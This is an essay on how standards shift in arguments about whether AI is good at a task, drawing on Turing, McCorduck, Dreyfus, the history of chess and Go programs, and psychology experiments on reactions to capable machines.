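# Moving goalposts in arguments about whether AI is good at a task: comparisons with animals, average people and the best humans

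## How the argument usually runs

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard for success after somebody has met it, so that the success no longer counts. People make this accusation in all sorts of arguments, but it is especially common in disputes about artificial intelligence, where programs keep reaching levels of skill that somebody once named as the mark of real ability. The complaint is about as old as the electronic computer. It is sometimes fair, but it can be hard to tell when, because most of these disputes mix several questions.

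In an invented example, two colleagues, Ruth and Sam, argue on and off for some years about a company's program that finds its way through a city. At first the program gets stuck in dead ends, and Sam says a rat in a maze does better. After the company improves it, Ruth points out that it now beats any rat. Sam agrees, but says an ordinary tourist would still reach the cathedral sooner. The next version beats the tourists, and Sam says it is nowhere near as good as the city's best taxi driver. A year later it beats her too, on every route anyone tries. Sam says this is to be expected, because the program holds the whole map and no driver could.

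Across his first three remarks, Sam changes the comparison class, the group against which people measure a system. He starts with rats, moves on to tourists and ends with a single outstanding driver. In his last remark he keeps the same driver but changes the conditions, asking whether the program would beat her if it didn't have the map, or if she had one too.

Each of these remarks may be true, and Sam has not contradicted himself, because a program can be both better than a rat and worse than a tourist. But he never said beforehand which group mattered or under what conditions, so no result would oblige him to concede.

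Because of the same gap, the phrase "human-level" is nearly useless unless the speaker names the group of people and the conditions. It means equal to the measured performance of some group, so the program was human-level when it matched the tourists and again, much later, when it matched the driver. "Superhuman" means better than the best human measured. It needs stated conditions just as much, which is why Sam's point about the map is worth considering.

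### Three questions in one quarrel

Ruth and Sam are arguing about how well the program navigates and, since Sam minds that it looks things up, about how it navigates. Neither has raised the question behind both disputes, which is whether navigating a city that well shows intelligence. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Even if the program gets every route right, it could have searched a map or learned the streets by wandering them. People could know exactly how it searches and still disagree about what "intelligent" should cover. And someone who has decided that no machine is intelligent still can't tell from that whether the program or the driver will get to the station first.

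A real case shows how widely the answers can differ. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, describes it in her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019). One afternoon at Stanford in 1965, a visiting Soviet computer scientist, Andrei Yershov, sat down at a teletype to try Doctor, a program that played the part of a psychotherapist. He knew he was typing to a machine, but when the program prompted him to talk about his family, he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while his hosts stood around him, embarrassed.

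The program kept up a fairly intimate conversation with a simple method. The linguist Emily Bender describes it in an encyclopedia article (Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*), using ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 and whose best-known version was also called Doctor. Its rules swapped "I" and "you", turned statements into questions with stock phrases, and produced ready-made sentences when the user typed certain keywords. Weizenbaum also chose the setting of a therapist's office, where one party needs to know hardly anything about the world. As to intelligence, McCorduck came away feeling that she had watched two minds connect, while Bender discusses the same family of programs under the heading of a parlor trick. Nothing in their accounts suggests that they disagree about what such a program could do at a teletype.

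Some people argue that a machine's method shouldn't count. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman summed up the test for machines that his colleague Alan Turing had proposed. As Newman understood it, a judge may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method" and has to judge the machine on whether it finds correct answers reasonably quickly. McCorduck makes a similar point with the old comparison that birds and aeroplanes both fly, though they don't work in quite the same way.

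This seems right as a rule for scoring a contest, but it isn't enough for working out what the score predicts. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given test, from competence, what it can do when nothing irrelevant hinders it. Knowing how the system does the task is often the best clue to how much the two differ. McCorduck herself repeats a warning of this kind from the 2017 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. Error rates in labelling images had fallen from 28% in 2010 to less than 3% in 2016, against about 5% for people, and programs had beaten professionals at poker. But the survey also acknowledged that such champion programs faltered if someone changed the task even slightly. Sam's remark about the map is therefore a decent reason to expect the program to have trouble in a city where the map is out of date, though a poor reason to deny that it won.

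### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Its best-known statement comes from McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think*, the history of the field that she first published in 1979. Every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, she observed, such as play good checkers or solve simple but relatively informal problems, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking". The blog Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces the sentence under the heading "The AI Effect". (The page reference that circulates with it is to the second edition, of 2004, so 1979 is certainly the date of the book and only probably the date of the sentence.)

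McCorduck's observation doesn't show that any particular critic promised to be impressed and then went back on it, since the critics may have been different people each time. Elsewhere in the book she does discuss one particular critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. In her summary of the chapter on him, she writes that his demands "continue to be met. (Or do they?)" She presents him as so committed to his view that he finds only what he expects to find, and adds that scientists committed to the opposite view do the same.

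Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at Stanford's AI laboratory and later at the Xerox research centre PARC, expressed the idea in one line around 1970. Two versions exist, and they differ in substance. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, quoted it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and called it Tesler's Theorem. Tesler writes in his online CV that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

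Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field. Once a program works, it gets another name and is no longer counted as AI. Getting machines to read printed characters was once a core problem of AI, and engineers now treat it as a standard product. McCorduck noticed this too, and called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. This is bad for the researchers' reputation, but it can happen without anyone changing their mind.

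The version that Tesler claims as his own is about intelligence itself. He explains that many people define humanity partly by its allegedly unique intelligence, so whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Taken literally, this definition of intelligence rules out an intelligent machine, because any task a machine manages no longer counts. Tesler was describing a habit in other people, and nobody explicitly defends the definition. But it suggests a useful test, which is to ask a critic whether any performance, stated now, would count as intelligence.

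Turing had described something similar even earlier, in a 1948 report, but gave a different cause. He wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Someone who can explain and predict its behaviour feels little temptation to see intelligence in it, so two people could disagree about the same machine simply because one of them had found out its rules. In the 1952 broadcast he imagined a listener who, after a full explanation, says impatiently that a machine could do all that, "but I wouldn't call it thinking". He suggested that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. Newman thought the listener was begging the question. He compared the explanation to looking through binoculars at the pictures in the churches of Ravenna, which then appear as little coloured stones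 with cement in between.

On Tesler's account, people stop calling a machine intelligent because it succeeded, and on Turing's, because somebody explained how it works. Sam could be doing either. It would look like Tesler's case if he had dropped the driver as his standard as soon as the program beat her, and like Turing's if he had been impressed until he heard about the map.

Moving the goalposts also has an innocent explanation in many cases. Bailey, in *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, explains that people once believed only a superintelligent machine could beat the best humans at chess, because humans bring many abilities to the game and people assumed a machine would need all of them. Then a program that could only play chess won. In Bailey's terms, strong AI has intelligence at or above the human level and weak AI handles one narrowly defined task, so people had discovered that weak AI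 could do a task they had assigned to strong AI. On this reading, they learned something about the task and reasonably revised their opinion. The weakness of this defence is that it can be used after any success. "That only needed weak AI" is informative if the speaker can say what the narrow program still can't do, in terms that somebody could check. Otherwise, it is hard to distinguish from "That's not thinking".

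People still make this accusation. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's argument that most people in 1995, if shown today's systems, would have called their intelligence humanlike and perhaps superhuman. The friend may be right, but this is a guess, and what people said at the time would be better evidence. The question also has financial consequences. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel has to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as humans across most mental tasks, though there is no agreed definition).

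### Fair play for the machine

Complaints about how people test machines go back to a lecture Turing gave in 1947. He was answering an argument from mathematical logic. For certain logical systems, no machine can determine whether every formula is provable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods and should eventually find the answer.

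He replied that "fair play must be given to the machine", objecting to a harsher rule for its errors than for a person's. The machine could be made to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make blunders when they try new techniques, and we readily discount these and let them try again, whereas the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". The theorems apply to a machine that must never be wrong, and they do not establish how much intelligence a machine might display if it were allowed to make mistakes.

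Turing also argued that a human mathematician has had years of training, which he compared to putting programs into a machine, so it would be unreasonable to expect the machine to work out everything by itself. "No man adds very much to the body of knowledge", he said, and asked why anyone should expect more of a machine. McCorduck later made a similar point in a piece for the website Edge, writing that machines don't yet think like Einstein, but neither do most people, and we don't question their humanity for that.

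The better-known remark came three years after the lecture, in Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought it would be as wrong to penalise a man for losing "a race against an aeroplane" as to penalise a machine for not being beautiful. He wanted to be fair to both the person and the machine, and people who quote only the half about the machine miss this point. The typed messages keep out looks and physical speed, which have no bearing on what the game is meant to find out.

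Turing admitted that his imitation game does not treat the two sides equally. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. Turing called this objection very strong. He replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine plays the game well anyway, so a pass is good evidence but a failure is hard to interpret.

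In the same paper, Turing described an argument that Ruth would recognise. The critic grants that machines can do everything mentioned so far but adds that "you will never be able to make one to do X". His examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing said that people usually offered no support for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the limited machines they had seen. Describing how a machine could do one of these things made little impression, because the listener would find the method "rather base".

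Turing still set a demanding standard. In his 1947 lecture he expected that a program to beat an average chess player would probably be quite easy to write, but he said he would not consider such a victory very significant, because he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. He stated this standard and his reason for it in advance, so nobody whose program beat an average player could accuse him of moving the goalposts.

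### Standards that come down

Standards can also fall, because someone who wants to announce a success has as much reason to lower them as a doubter has to raise them. Lowered standards attract less notice, since the people best placed to see the change are often the ones making the announcement. Ruth's company could have timed its program against a few lost tourists, on streets where the program had already practised, and advertised human-level navigation. Anyone judging one of these disputes has to check whether the standard has been raised or lowered.

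Much of the goalpost-moving involves benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Bender argues that researchers have oversold benchmarks as measures of general ability. Her examples are ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled pictures, and SuperGLUE, a bundle of language tasks. She says ImageNet's size and SuperGLUE's claimed variety came to be treated as evidence of generality, which led to unsupported claims about "visual understanding" and "natural language understanding". She adds that much corporate marketing in AI relies on claims that systems meet or exceed human performance.

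She sets a high standard, regarding claims about a system's capabilities as unsupported unless they come with a theory of how the system produces its right answers. Few people apply that standard when judging human skill, such as a taxi driver's. But her narrower point, that a score on a finite set of tasks measures performance only on those tasks, holds even if one rejects that standard.

Other benchmarks are designed to avoid the opposite fault, which is rewarding machines for what they already do well. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks now in its third version, is built to be easy for people and hard for AI.

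Any claim that a system has matched or beaten people also depends on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. Announcements have long failed to name the group. In his 1947 lecture, Turing said Claude Shannon had told him of winning chess games by following a rule of thumb, and added that "the skill of his opponents is not stated".

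## Checking whether a standard really moved

When Ruth accuses Sam of moving the goalposts, she is making a claim about the past. She is saying that he set a standard, that the program met it, and that he then asked for more. She can check this against what he said and when he said it. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Did the same person state both standards?
2. Did that person state the earlier standard before the result?
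3. Did they offer it as sufficient for the conclusion, or only as necessary?
4. Did the system meet it on its own terms?

Someone has moved the goalposts only if they said in advance that meeting a certain standard would be enough to show that a machine is good at a task, and then asked for more after a machine actually met it. If any part of this is missing, they haven't moved the goalposts, although they may still be wrong about the machine.

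Two people can hold different standards for decades without either changing theirs. A standard that somebody remembers only after the result is weak evidence, since most of us are poor judges of what would have impressed us ten years ago. A standard's terms include the opponent, the rules and any deadline.

It is harder to tell whether a standard was meant as sufficient or necessary. A standard is sufficient if meeting it is enough for a machine to qualify, as in "if a program beats the world champion, I'll call it intelligent". It is necessary if failing it is enough to rule the machine out, as in "no program that loses to a child is intelligent". In conversation, people tend to express both as "it can't even play chess", and many of these disputes start that way. If someone said only that an intelligent machine would have to play chess, they have to drop that objection when a machine does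 so, but they can still hold any others they had.

Sam didn't move the goalposts on this point. He said that a rat did better than the program, and the program later beat the rats, but he never said that beating a rat would be enough. He passes because he committed himself to so little, so someone can pass these checks without having argued well.

### The ten-year forecast

The most famous standard in computer chess came from optimists about AI. On 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. The talk appeared the following January as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and his colleague Allen Newell described the content as joint work, so it is fair to hold both men to the prediction.

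It helps to check the printed version of the forecast. A chess player whose recollections appear in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers laughing at it, because he knew too much about chess to believe it. He also remembers it as part of an inaugural address in 1956, which is the wrong year. The mistake does little harm here, but a wrong year could decide a dispute about whether someone made a claim before or after a particular result.

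*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, quotes Simon's prediction that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon also predicted that, by the same deadline, computers would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed.

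That last remark matters for the third check because it shows that Simon did not offer the championship as a test of whether machines could think. He thought they already did. So a critic who says that winning at chess doesn't show thought disagrees with Simon, but hasn't moved a standard set by his forecast.

The prediction failed as a forecast. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous online list of AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. Defenders of the prediction had already begun to soften it. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes a remark that Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, made at a RAND symposium in November 1966, a year before the deadline. Papert called the prediction reasonable as a statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future". That is much easier to defend than a forecast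 that a computer would be champion by 1967. If Dreyfus, who was no friend of Papert's, quoted him fairly, Papert was lowering the standard. But Papert was speaking for himself, and his remark doesn't show that Simon retreated.

### The philosopher and the ten-year-old

Dreyfus wrote his RAND paper to compare such claims with what programs could actually do. Chess programs couldn't do much. A program from Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six board. A program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship Simon had promised was only two years away.

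Dreyfus himself then lost to a program in 1967 (*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*). The program was Mac Hack, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert had arranged the game and enjoyed the result enormously. According to his *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI newsletter SIGART reprinted the moves with only a phrase from Dreyfus's own paper as comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus replied indignantly that this was a misquotation, because he had stated a fact and made no prediction.

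He was right about that sentence. The newsletter had dropped the word "Still" and the clause about the coming championship, both of which show that he was describing 1965. At least one magazine had understood him this way before the game. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, a June 1966 piece reported his view that no computer could *yet* play decent chess. In a note to his book, Dreyfus complained that Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* had spread the other reading, that he had said no computer ever would. In a footnote, Papert attributed the confusion to a pun on "No program can", which may mean that no such program exists or that none could exist.

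Even as a report, the sentence was a little too strong. Four pages earlier, Dreyfus had quoted a description of two games played by a 1957 IBM program as "passable amateur" chess. He never said what he counted as amateur play, so it is hard to tell whether the program had already met the standard.

His defence also covers only the sentence that people were laughing at. Elsewhere in the paper he made predictions about chess and argued for them. To choose a move, a program has to evaluate positions, which requires definitions of things like "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming. Some of those factors, in turn, depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the definition as precise as the moment requires and leaves the rest vague. Dreyfus thought a programmer would have to either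 cut the definition short, making the program play crudely, or follow up every connection, in which case the program would get stuck in a loop and be unable to play. At that point the limits of such programs would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

He therefore put chess and Go among the activities that digital computers could manage only to a small extent. He said significant progress on these activities would require an entirely different kind of machine. Near the end, he wrote that digital computers seemed close to the limit of what they could do.

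Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it merely played creditable tournament chess, then he was denying only that machines would be superhuman, and he had no grounds for calling people deluded when they hoped only for ordinary human competence. If he said yes, then his way of finding the boundary had already misled him once, and nobody could tell where else to trust it. Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus had not said what would count. His prediction had no terms for a program to meet, so nobody could show whether he had moved it.

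Papert also found a standard changing within a single argument. Dreyfus had discussed betting on horses, where one more fact might always matter, such as the jockey's quarrel with the owner. He wrote that a machine that left out some of these facts would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert pointed out that any human would also sometimes do worse than some other human. He concluded that Dreyfus used "intelligence" to mean never missing anything when he was proving what machines couldn't do, but to mean what ordinary people have when he was criticising actual programs. Papert's memo is a hostile draft and often unfair, but his reading of the horse-racing passage is accurate. The passage shows that people can switch standards without a new result to prompt them.

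### Deep Blue, and Hofstadter's bored chess player

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter listed questions about the future of AI and guessed at the answers. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He guessed that there might be, but that they would have general intelligence and not only play chess. Such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

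Hofstadter's claim is much easier to check than anything Dreyfus wrote about chess. He claimed that a program able to beat everyone would have to be generally intelligent, so he treated winning as sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He called this speculation, but he said plainly that an unbeatable program with no other abilities would refute it.

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. According to Bailey, it could do nothing except play chess.

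Hofstadter had already given up his guess. In February 1996 an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match by 4 to 2. Soon afterwards Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but chess could be played without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. He kept to this view after the 1997 match. In a 2013 profile in *The Atlantic*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess and asked what anyone could learn from that about how people play it.

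In this case the standard really did move. The person who dropped it had stated it himself, well before the result, and had offered it as sufficient. The only oddity is that he dropped it a year before any machine fully met it. But it is harder to call this cheating. He could have kept his 1979 claim by declaring Deep Blue generally intelligent, which would have been absurd, so he withdrew the claim and said what had changed his mind.

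Kasparov complained that IBM's team could study all his published games before the 1997 match, while he had hardly any recent games by the machine to prepare from. He also objected that the team changed the program between games, which the rules allowed. Both complaints are about the fourth check, whether the machine met the standard under fair terms, and neither raises the standard above beating the champion. One can take them seriously and still agree that Kasparov lost a match whose rules he had accepted.

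Simon's forecast also needs a strict reading here. AGIRecord gives 1997 as the year a computer took the world title, but the title was not at stake when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and he was still champion afterwards. Few people would insist on this distinction when judging how strong the machine was, but a forecaster who had bet money on the exact words might well insist on it, and would have a case.

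### Two standards for Go

In Go, programs did much worse than in chess for a long time. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, outlines the history in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), quoting an earlier article of his own. In 1997 the best program in the world, Handtalk, won a prize of 250,000 Taiwan dollars for beating an 11-year-old child with an 11-stone handicap, meaning that the program started with 11 extra stones on the board. Until September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1.

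Both the Handtalk story and the story of the ten-year-old at the chessboard rely on how well the reader assumes a child plays. Dreyfus said the ten-year-old was a novice. Alexander gives only the age of Handtalk's opponent, and an 11-year-old who plays Go for prize money may be far better than most adults. Without knowing the child's strength, we can't say much about how good Handtalk was, except that it needed a huge head start.

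In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, *The New York Times* ran an article by George Johnson on why Go was so much harder than chess for computers. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told him that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo did it in less than nineteen years. Hut's remark, which people often cite as a goalpost, was only a forecast of when a computer would win, and it was badly wrong. Someone could have made the same forecast and consistently said that the winning program would be no more intelligent than a pocket calculator.

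Johnson came closer to setting a standard. He wrote that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. He said this beforehand, and AlphaGo won without a handicap. The claim is vague, since a "sign" may be less than proof, but it is roughly what an accuser needs. The accuser would still have to find Johnson himself saying, after 2016, that Go didn't count, because someone else saying so wouldn't show that Johnson had changed his standard.

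### The composite critic

Claims by different people don't show that any one of them moved a standard. The remarks in this section could be combined to suggest a single opponent in retreat: "First they said that a computer couldn't play amateur chess. Then they said that a champion would need general intelligence. Then they said that Go would take a hundred years." The first remark is a clipped quotation from Dreyfus. The second is a guess by Hofstadter, not a new standard that Dreyfus set after losing to Mac Hack. The third comes from an astrophysicist whose remarks here don't mention chess.

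This imaginary opponent is a composite critic, made up of statements by different people at different times, presented as if one person had made them all and kept abandoning his earlier position. He is very easy to refute because he is credited with everything any critic has said. Writers usually create him by using a pronoun instead of naming people. Bailey quotes an example by Kevin Kelly, who wrote in *Wired* in 2014 that in earlier days "we would have said" that only a superintelligent machine could drive a car or win at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Once machines had done these things, Kelly went on, we considered the achievement obviously mechanical. He names nobody who said both things. Hofstadter would have been a fair example for chess. Kelly would have needed other people for driving and *Jeopardy!*, and they may exist, but readers can't identify them from "we".

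Opinion in general may still have shifted. If most educated people in 1979 expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent, and most in 1999 did not, that is worth knowing, even if we can't name one person who changed their mind. But a claim about proportions of people needs surveys, or at least a decent sample of what people wrote. A few memorable quotations from each decade can't establish it, because people who are satisfied by a result tend to stop arguing about it. Those still objecting after each success either always wanted more or are newcomers who never accepted the old standard. A reader who hears only from them will get the impression that people keep raising the standard, even if each person has been consistent.

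Critics of AI build composites too, and Dreyfus's account of computer chess comes close to being one. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that their program was good in the opening, though not yet fully debugged. The next year the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that machines could answer master play with textbook moves up to some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play a good game. Dreyfus presented these claims as a single growing myth and blamed Newell, Shaw and Simon for it.

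Papert looked up the Wiener quotation and found that the next sentence read, "when they go wrong they will go very wrong and commit absurdities". He also objected that Wiener was no leader in the field that Dreyfus was attacking, and that nobody could answer charges against unnamed researchers. Papert was right on both points, but Dreyfus could name some people who really had exaggerated. Donald Michie, a leading British researcher, wrote in October 1968 that machines could "play chess at championship level", when, on Dreyfus's assessment, the best of them was a class C amateur. That justifies the charge of exaggeration against Michie, but not against Simon.

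### A revision with a name and dates on it

Dreyfus is also an example of someone who revised a standard over many years and explained his reasons as he went. His revisions are unusually easy to follow because *What Computers Still Can't Do* reprints the main text of his 1972 book with the introductions he wrote for the 1979 and 1992 editions.

In 1972 he admitted that Mac Hack had beaten him, "a rank amateur", and had won a few tournament games. But he still thought the program had reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. He argued that people avoid counting out thousands of moves because they have a sense of how the game is developing, which lets them "zero in" on the part of the board that matters.

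Then the programs got better. In July 1976 CHESS 4.5, from Northwestern University, won the class B section of an American tournament with five wins and no losses. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong class A players. In his 1979 introduction, Dreyfus called these results unexpected and impressive, and wrote that they required him to reconsider how people and computers differ in playing chess. He now found his earlier account inadequate because it did not explain why masters have to play and study thousands of games before they can zero in.

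Dreyfus's new explanation was that a master sees a position as similar to ones he remembers, and in terms of what Dreyfus called aspects. One aspect is being overextended, which means having advanced further than one can support. Whether a player is overextended depends on his long-range plan as well as the arrangement of the pieces. A program uses features, such as the total value of each side's pieces, which it can calculate without reference to a plan. CHESS 4.5 made up for this by looking at around 3 million positions, while a master looks at fewer than 100 and, Dreyfus said, still plays far better.

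He then wrote that wherever expertise comes from experience, we can expect to keep finding "some experts who outperform even the most sophisticated programs". In 1965 he had doubted that a program of this type could play even mediocre chess unless somebody found a way round the loop in its definitions. By 1979 he was saying only that the best people would stay ahead. His standard had moved from amateurs to the very best players, much as Sam's moved from tourists to the taxi driver.

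On most of the checks, this is a real change of standard. Dreyfus stated both versions himself, the earlier one well before the result. CHESS 4.5 ran on an ordinary digital computer, and most people would call beating experts with one a significant development, though Dreyfus had never defined that phrase. The accusation is weaker on sufficiency. Dreyfus was wrong to claim that digital computers would get stuck at chess, but he had never promised to call a machine intelligent if it didn't. He should have admitted that his chess prediction had gone badly, and in the 1979 introduction he comes fairly close to doing so.

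Dreyfus was returning to an old standard when he went on, in the same introduction, from chess to programs for understanding stories and conversation, where he thought nothing much had improved since 1972. In his 1965 RAND paper, he had already classed the everyday use of language as "totally intractable" for digital computers, a stronger claim than he made about chess.

His new standard for chess, unlike the old one, was one that a program could meet, and after 1997 it was very hard to defend. In the 1992 introduction, he had already written that his work since 1965 could be seen as "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition". The intuition was that building intelligence out of explicit facts and rules would eventually fail, though he conceded that nobody had proved it impossible. This is much narrower than his original claim, which was about digital computers in general.

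## Why people change the standard

Dreyfus wrote down what he had changed and why. Most people keep no such record, and few could reliably explain why chess programs impress them less than they used to. Psychologists can avoid relying on such explanations by randomly assigning people to groups, telling one group that a machine is involved and another group something else, and comparing their judgments. If the groups are large and their judgments differ, the mention of the machine probably caused the difference.

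### Traits that machines lack

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, took up the question when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they noticed people discussing these results often seemed defensive and turned to what the program couldn't yet do. According to social identity theory, people define themselves partly by contrast with groups they don't belong to. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become one of those groups. If so, people might protect the contrast by changing their idea of what makes someone human.

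The researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things machines also do to some extent, such as using language and logic, remembering and recognising faces, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. To check this division, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The gap between the ratings was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20. That included doing computations, where machines have been far ahead since the 1940s, so ratings like these evidently measure something looser than skill.

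In the main test, about 400 people read the article "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and about as many read one on the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

Santoro and Monin then tested whether participants were reacting to any non-human thing described in human terms, or had guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Neither explanation accounted for the result, and in a final experiment, mentioning that AI was advancing was enough to produce it. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

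Santoro and Monin called their finding the AI effect, though it isn't the one that McCorduck and Tesler described. People who read about AI rated what machines seemed to lack as more essential to being human. The two psychologists had also expected people to play down the abilities that machines now share, but those who read about AI did not rate logic or language as less essential.

The participants in these experiments also didn't judge a machine's work. A person can decide that humour is more essential to humanity than she used to think and still admit that AlphaGo plays better Go than anyone alive. Sam could do the same when he compares the program with the taxi driver. He would be moving the goalposts only if he used the new emphasis on humour as a reason to deny that the program navigates well.

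The results are also a little old. In their summary for SPSP, an American society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made such programs familiar. They ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened by them, but do not answer the question.

### When machines make people seem less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a more humanlike machine can lower people's opinion of humans. This suggests that people don't always react to capable machines by defending what is special about humans.

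In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing to music or doing parkour. Both groups read the same description of it as a rescue robot. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind. Then, in what looked like a separate survey, everyone considered three ways of treating workers: replacing their meals with nutritional shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and making them wear wristbands that track every movement. Support was low in both groups but somewhat higher among people who had seen the robot dance, at 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 among those who had seen it do parkour.

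Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation, in which seeing two things as alike moves people's judgments of them closer together. When a robot seems to have feelings, people see it as more like a person, and they also see people as a little more like robots. Because almost everyone still thinks a robot has less of a mind than a human does, this lowers their judgment of humans.

A second experiment, with 451 people, tested this explanation. Participants rated how well various statements described people in general, such as that they are mechanical and cold, like a robot. The dancing robot again made people seem less human than the parkour robot did, with dehumanisation scores of 3.32 and 2.99. For half the participants, though, the description added that the robot could see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Among them the result was reversed, with scores of 2.83 for the dancing robot and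 3.16 for the parkour robot. Participants apparently contrasted people with the robot when it was this unlike a person.

These differences are modest. Everyone in both experiments saw a robot, so the results show how a dancing robot compares with a jumping one, but not how people would have rated each other with no robot around. *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a news item from Kim's university, LSE, reports a result closer to ordinary life. In another of the studies, people who had met an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their staff.

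Both sets of findings can be true, since someone may think that love is essential to being human and also find the people in a warehouse slightly robotic. But together they make it hard to believe that people have a single defensive reaction to clever machines. Kim and McGill asked participants how threatened they felt by the robot, and controlling for their answers barely changed the result. In a further experiment, they found that the robot's social and emotional abilities produced the effect but purely cognitive ones did not, so a program that only plays Go would presumably not change how people see each other.

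### The same work under two labels

Labelling experiments are closer to the usual argument about AI because participants judge an actual piece of work. Researchers keep the work the same and change only who they say made it.

Hedrih (2023) describes four experiments by Kobe Millet and colleagues in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*. Participants judged two works at a time and were told that a person had made one and an AI system the other, although both came from the same kind of source. The works were two pieces of AI music for 206 Dutch students, two paintings by a human for 298 British residents, two paintings by an AI system called AICAN for another 404, and posters for a final group of 800. In every experiment, people reported less awe for the work labeled as AI, and the poster group was also less inclined to buy it. With the AICAN paintings, the difference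 appeared only among participants who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human.

This design is good at detecting a bias, but it doesn't measure the bias's size well. When people choose between two works of similar merit and the only difference they've been told about is who made them, even a slight preference for human work may decide their choice.

Experiments in which each reader judges a single text give a better idea of the size of the disclosure penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that telling readers about the use of AI had no meaningful effect on their evaluations. A later paper by the same researchers, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reported 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants, most of which showed a penalty. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*,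 a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, puts the average penalty at 6.2%, which would lower a rating of 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

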